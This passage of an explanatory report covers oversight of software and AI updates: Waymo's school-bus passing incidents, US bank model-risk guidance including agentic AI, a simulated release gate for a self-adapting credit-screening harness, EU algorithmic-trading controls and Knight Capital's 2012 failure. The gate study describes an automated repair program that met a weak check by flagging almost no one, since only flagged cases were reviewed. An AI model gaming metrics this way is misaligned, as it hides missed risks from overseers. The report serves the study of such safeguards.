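The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus with active signals over keeping out of another vehicle's way. Waymo tested the change before releasing it, but its cars passed stopped school buses again on 12 and 14 January 2026.

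The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the earlier incident. An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who advises cars from a distance. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

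This looks like a different fault with the same result. The car drove on because a person gave it the wrong answer, not because its software had determined that it was blocking the bus. The findings are preliminary, and the board was still investigating both incidents in March 2026. But a recall that repairs one cause can leave others in place, and testing only the software would not have revealed this one.

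The remote assistant was supposed to be a redundant check, but in this case it would have been safer to keep to the car's initial decision to stop. Waymo could require a second person to separately confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus, as the AI Act does for face matches. This would make children safer, though cars would wait a few seconds longer.

Cameras on the school buses provided a more independent check. They record vehicles that pass the stop arm, and the school district reported the incidents. Waymo controlled neither the cameras nor the reports. For most faults in driving software, no outside party keeps such a record. If an update made cars brake slightly too late for cyclists, the cyclists might notice, but nobody would count the incidents.

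### Approval before release or correction afterwards

The case for requiring approval in advance is strong where an update can endanger people who never chose to use the product. Schoolchildren in Austin could not refuse Waymo's August release or go back to the previous version. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports a demand that the company stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. An authority that had approved the safety case could have imposed this restriction at once by narrowing the conditions in which the cars were allowed to drive.

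Approval would have caught the fault only if the tests included a situation that triggered it. A stopped school bus is an obvious test, and requiring prediction software to pass it again after any change would take little effort. But the fault came from a new component interacting with an old feature, and there are far too many such combinations to test them all. Waymo knows of no incident that exposed the problem between the August release and its broad deployment in mid-September.

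Approval also delays repairs. If the November fix had needed a 27-day review, the length of MIM's quickest device clearance, the last cars would have received it in mid-December instead of on 17 November. Waymo says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. If that figure is right, delaying software improvements is itself a safety risk, although a good average is weak evidence that a particular update is safe.

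Correction after release works best when faults are easy to see and the company can update every vehicle. Waymo had both advantages, since it owned the whole fleet and did not have to persuade anyone to install the fix. Some private owners would postpone the update and keep driving with the fault.

The American approach could require more before release and still be fast. Regulators could have required Waymo to show an outside assessor that the August version passed a fixed set of tests for dangerous situations, and then to release it first to a small part of the fleet while schools were in session. An urgent fix could go out after the company's own tests and be reviewed by the outside assessor afterward. This exemption would need limits, because a fix that makes a car more cautious does not always make it safer. For example, a car that stops for every yellow bus, even one without its lights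 flashing, may be hit from behind.

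## Banks and trading firms: independent validation and stop controls

Checks on an update can also come from inside the company. Large American banks have long had employees examine models they did not build and demand changes. At trading firms, a faulty program can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone works out what is wrong, so their rules also include automatic limits and a control that cancels every open order at once.

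### How a bank checks a model

Banks use models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, what a bond is worth or which payments look fraudulent. *Model risk* is the danger of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or used for the wrong purpose. For 15 years the main American text on the subject was *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks.

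SR 11-7 called on each bank to keep an inventory of the models it was using, was developing or had recently retired. Validators were generally supposed to be people who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in the result. Developers could do some of the testing, but an independent person had to review their work critically. Validators examined the model's design, monitored it in use and compared its predictions with what happened. If a credit model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 3% did, they would ask whether it needed recalibrating.

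The guiding principle was *effective challenge*, which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. According to the Federal Reserve, it depends on incentives, competence and influence. In April 2025, the expert testers of GPT-4o were competent enough to sense a problem with the model but lacked the influence to delay its release.

Effective challenge is a form of redundant checking within one company. It protects against a developer's blind spots better than against pressure on the whole bank, because validators and developers have the same employer. Government examiners add an outside check, but they mainly assess how the bank manages its models and do not approve each one.

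### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced the earlier guidance on 17 April. The Federal Reserve issued the revision jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All those the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
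| Frequency of checks | A review of each model at least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose and method, its changes and the available data |
| Changes to a model | Validation of material changes | The frequency and scope of changes help determine when and how the bank validates |
| Independence | Validators generally have no role in developing or using the model | Experts need "sufficient independence", and rigour matters more than organisational structure |
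| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Common industry practice |

A yearly review was too infrequent for a model that changes quickly. A bank that retrained its fraud model every night would use 365 versions between reviews. SR 26-2 lets the bank choose a more suitable interval, but it also lets the bank check less often than before. Its general principles apply to a fraud model that adjusts itself, but it has no specific guidance on such models, so the bank has to decide which changes need a new validation.

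Comparing such models' predictions with outcomes is difficult because the outcomes may arrive late. Suppose a bank uses a credit model to predict which borrowers will default within a year, and retrains it every month. By the time the bank can judge January's version, it has released twelve newer ones. The bank would have to test each new version on past loans before release, and could also limit how much a customer's score may change from one version to the next. Fraud models can be checked sooner because customers often report a fraudulent payment within weeks.

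Under SR 26-2, banks generally validate a model before its first use, but an urgent business need may justify using it earlier. The bank should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This exception is useful in a crisis, when old models may suddenly stop working. Banks could also use it as an excuse to rush, because the guidance does not define "urgent".

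The greatest change is in the guidance's force. SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. According to the law firm Davis Polk, this is a deliberate break with the past, when examiners treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, but an examiner would need to point to more than a missed annual review. This spares banks some pointless paperwork but makes it harder to correct a weak validation team before its mistakes cause losses.

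### No settled guidance for generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions on a user's behalf, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must choose suitable controls for these systems under their own risk management practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI. Such a request invites comments and creates no duties. In October, *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) still described the request as forthcoming, and there is no sign that the agencies have published it since.

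The American Bankers Association welcomed the change, thanking the agencies and noting that the old guidance predated major technological developments (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). But according to American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, bankers now have to sort out many concerns about AI agents on their own.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners. The OCC (2026) calls AI "super intelligence", following a presidential order, and aims the framework mainly at generative and agentic systems. The OCC suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, even if the technology is simple. For instance, a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

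According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess a system after a material change. It may also adjust how often it checks the system, and how independent those checks are, based on how fast the system changes and whether it relies on a continuously updated model. The OCC framework also distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a person "on the loop", who watches and has a practical ability to intervene.

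None of this binds banks either, but examiners' questions can have some effect even without a rule. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three leading American regulators have been questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. To answer, a bank would at least need to know which systems it was running.

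### A release gate for credit software that changes itself

Akhtyamov's paper proposes letting an AI agent adapt a bank's credit-screening software in a way that a supervisor can review. The system may change only its *harness*: its instructions, the logic for using its tools and the small, ready-made checks it runs. The model's weights stay fixed, so this is not continual learning, but each edit is still an update. A reviewer can read an edit, see what prompted it and reverse it, whereas a change to the weights does not divide into named steps. But the system cannot learn anything that instructions and ready-made checks cannot express.

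Akhtyamov tested the idea in a simulation of a screening queue. Each case included a chain of company ownership and a name that matched, for example, a critical news report or a list of politically exposed people. The software flagged a case if the match was of a relevant type and the person held at least 25% through the first company in the chain. The supervisor then reinterpreted the rule by raising the threshold, excluding some types of match, or requiring the software to calculate the person's stake along the whole chain. Under the last rule, someone who owned 50% of a company that owned 40% of another would have a stake of 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% and would no longer need flagging.

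Each reinterpretation made the old software flag too many people. A program proposed repairs, starting with small edits such as a higher threshold. If these kept failing, it tried replacing the whole ownership check. Every proposal went through a release gate, which ran the current and proposed versions on stored cases and admitted the change only if it met two conditions:

- It clearly reduced the kind of error that had prompted it, with the whole 95% confidence interval for the reduction above zero.
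- It gave a wrong answer in no more than 0.5% of the cases that the current version got right.

In one run, the program proposed to stop treating formal designations, such as sanctions listings, as relevant matches. Among 4,561 past cases that the software should have cleared, this removed 287 false alarms and added four, a reduction of

(287 − 4) / 4,561 ≈ 6.2%

so the proposal easily met the first condition. But it also gave wrong answers in 864 of the 6,696 cases that the current version had got right, or 12.9%, mostly by clearing people whom the software should have flagged. The gate rejected it.

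The gate recorded each decision before any release. Each record contained a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so removing or reordering entries would leave a trace. The log included rejections, as do the records FDA recommends for medical devices.

### What the gate prevented

Over 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes. None of the 144 increased errors on a set of past cases that the gate never used.

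For comparison, Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a weaker rule, which admitted any change that reduced the errors visible in the latest 500 cases. This rule admitted 550 changes, 309 of them harmful. The table shows the effect on new cases for medium-severity reinterpretations. Each cell gives the false-alarm rate, then the missed-flag rate.

| Reinterpretation | No repair | Without the gate | With the gate |
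|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ownership threshold | 28.0%, 1.9% | 1.9%, 1.9% | 1.9%, 1.9% |
| Fewer types of match count | 36.9%, 1.8% | 2.0%, 79.7% | 2.0%, 1.8% |
| Stake calculated along the whole chain | 27.4%, 1.9% | 2.0%, 32.7% | 2.0%, 1.9% |

The weaker rule often eliminated false alarms by flagging hardly anyone, so the two methods looked equally good when judged only by false alarms.

It did so because analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones. If a change removes 100 false alarms and creates 200 missed flags, the analysts see all 100 improvements but only about ten of the new mistakes, so visible errors fall by 90 while total errors rise by 100. A recruitment tool has the same problem if it has no data on how rejected applicants would have performed. The weaker rule did well with the higher threshold only because flagging fewer people happened to be the right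 fix.

The gate was also too strict at times. For the most severe change to the ownership rule, the software was repaired in only five of ten runs, and the gate rejected exactly the right version 24 times. The average rate of false alarms stayed at 18.1%. When the tolerance was raised from 0.5% to 1%, the software was repaired in all ten runs and the gate admitted no harmful change. A bank would have to choose the tolerance before knowing whether rejecting a good change or admitting a harmful one would cost it more.

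### How far the result applies to a real bank

The zero is weaker evidence than it appears, as Akhtyamov acknowledges. The audit cases came from the same simulated period as the gate's cases and used the same labeling rule, so a change that passed on one set would almost always pass on the other. The results on later cases are more convincing because the share of missed flags stayed at about 2% in every setting.

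All the data were synthetic, and neither the screening agent nor the program that proposed changes was a language model. The program picked at random from a short list of possible edits, and the right repair was always available to it. A language model that rewrote the instructions freely could cause side effects that the stored cases would not reveal. The gate also applied the same test to about 83 proposals per run, without the shrinking error budget that Sun and colleagues use for long series of updates.

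The gate also needs past cases labeled correctly under each new rule. When Akhtyamov left the old labels in place, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly right. Someone at the bank must therefore write the supervisor's new interpretation as a rule that a computer can apply. If that person makes a mistake, the software will adapt to the mistake. Writing the rule is still a good use of human effort, because a short rule is much easier to check than a rewritten agent.

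The gate does not cover two dangers. If the bank's supplier changed the underlying model while the harness stayed the same, the gate would have nothing to test. The experiment also had no data on characteristics such as sex or ethnicity, so it could not show whether a repair led to discrimination. This matters in lending, which is why the EU treats credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI. The simulation did not include human approval, but a bank could add it before each release. The gate admitted 144 changes in 90 runs, so a reviewer would have had fewer than two decisions per run on average.

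### Trading rules: limits before, during and after a release

A trading program can send thousands of orders in the time it takes someone to read a warning, whereas a screening program that misses cases causes harm over days or weeks, which leaves time for an audit. The EU's main technical rules for firms that trade by algorithm are in Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018 and covers algorithms whether or not they learn.

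A firm must test a new or substantially updated algorithm in an environment separate from live trading. The tests must show that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, won't contribute to disorderly markets and still works under stress. A person designated by senior management must then authorise the release. This requirement comes close to a legal duty of manual release, which neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation imposes. The firm must also record when it made each material change, what the change was, who made it and who approved it.

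The next step is *controlled deployment*. Before the algorithm goes live, the firm limits the number of financial instruments it may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build up and the number of trading venues it may use. These limits cap the damage from a fault that the tests missed. If a new algorithm is allowed to hold at most €2 million of shares and their price falls by 10% before anyone reacts, the firm loses €200,000 on them. Without a position limit, the algorithm could keep buying as the price fell.

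Other controls work while the market is open. Automatic checks block orders whose price or size is out of bounds. Another control disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee switches it back on. The trader in charge and a risk function independent of the trader must both monitor the algorithm in real time. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.

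If these measures fail, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue where it trades. The regulation's term for this is *kill functionality*. Compliance staff must always be able to contact the people who can use it.

If an algorithm adjusted its own parameters throughout the day, the designated person could approve only its learning method and limits. The other controls would still work, since a cap on orders or positions does not depend on how the algorithm chooses its trades.

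### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a faulty software release. Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares at the time. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, described the failure in an October 2013 order.

The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new programme for orders from small investors, and Knight wrote code to let its order router take part. The router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Knight's engineers reused Power Peg's old activation switch for the new code.

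Power Peg had also become dangerous while it was unused. It was supposed to count the shares it had bought or sold and stop when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched it on, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

In late July 2012, Knight installed the new code on its servers in stages. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a review.

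When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received orders with the reused switch turned on, and activated Power Peg. While handling 212 orders from customers, the router made more than four million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion that it had not meant to sell. The loss averaged roughly

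$460 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10 million per minute

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Staff made the fault worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began to activate Power Peg as well. The software they had rolled back to had run safely for years only because nobody had been using the switch, and incoming orders now used it. Restoring an old checkpoint of an AI model carries a similar risk if the tools or data around the model have changed since.

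### Which controls would have helped

Knight's loss occurred because one server was running different software from the others. The new code worked, so testing it better would not have prevented the loss. Knight's router did not learn, but a company can validate a model perfectly and still have this problem if it does not check what is running on each machine. A program can do this check in seconds by comparing a digital fingerprint of the software on all eight servers.

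A second technician might also have noticed the missing copy by inspecting the servers. Someone who only read the first technician's report that the installation was complete would have made the same mistake. A review would have cost very little compared with the loss, though the order does not establish that it would have worked.

A 2010 SEC rule already required firms with direct access to the market to have financial limits and other controls, but it did not prevent Knight's failure. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule. The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The firm paid a $12 million penalty, much less than the failure itself had cost.

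Knight's staff also tried to diagnose the fault while the router kept trading, and they had no adequate procedure for such an incident. Kill functionality helps only if someone is willing to use it before the cause is clear. That person may hesitate because stopping a large trading firm disrupts its customers and leaves it with positions it cannot easily adjust. If the loss had built up evenly, stopping after two minutes would have limited it to about $20 million, plus the cost of selling or buying back the unwanted shares.

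An automatic limit avoids the hesitation. If the $2 million cap had been able to block orders, it would have stopped the router without anyone having to understand Power Peg. A cap can also halt a program that is working correctly on an unusually busy day, so a firm needs someone available who can examine the position and decide whether to restart.
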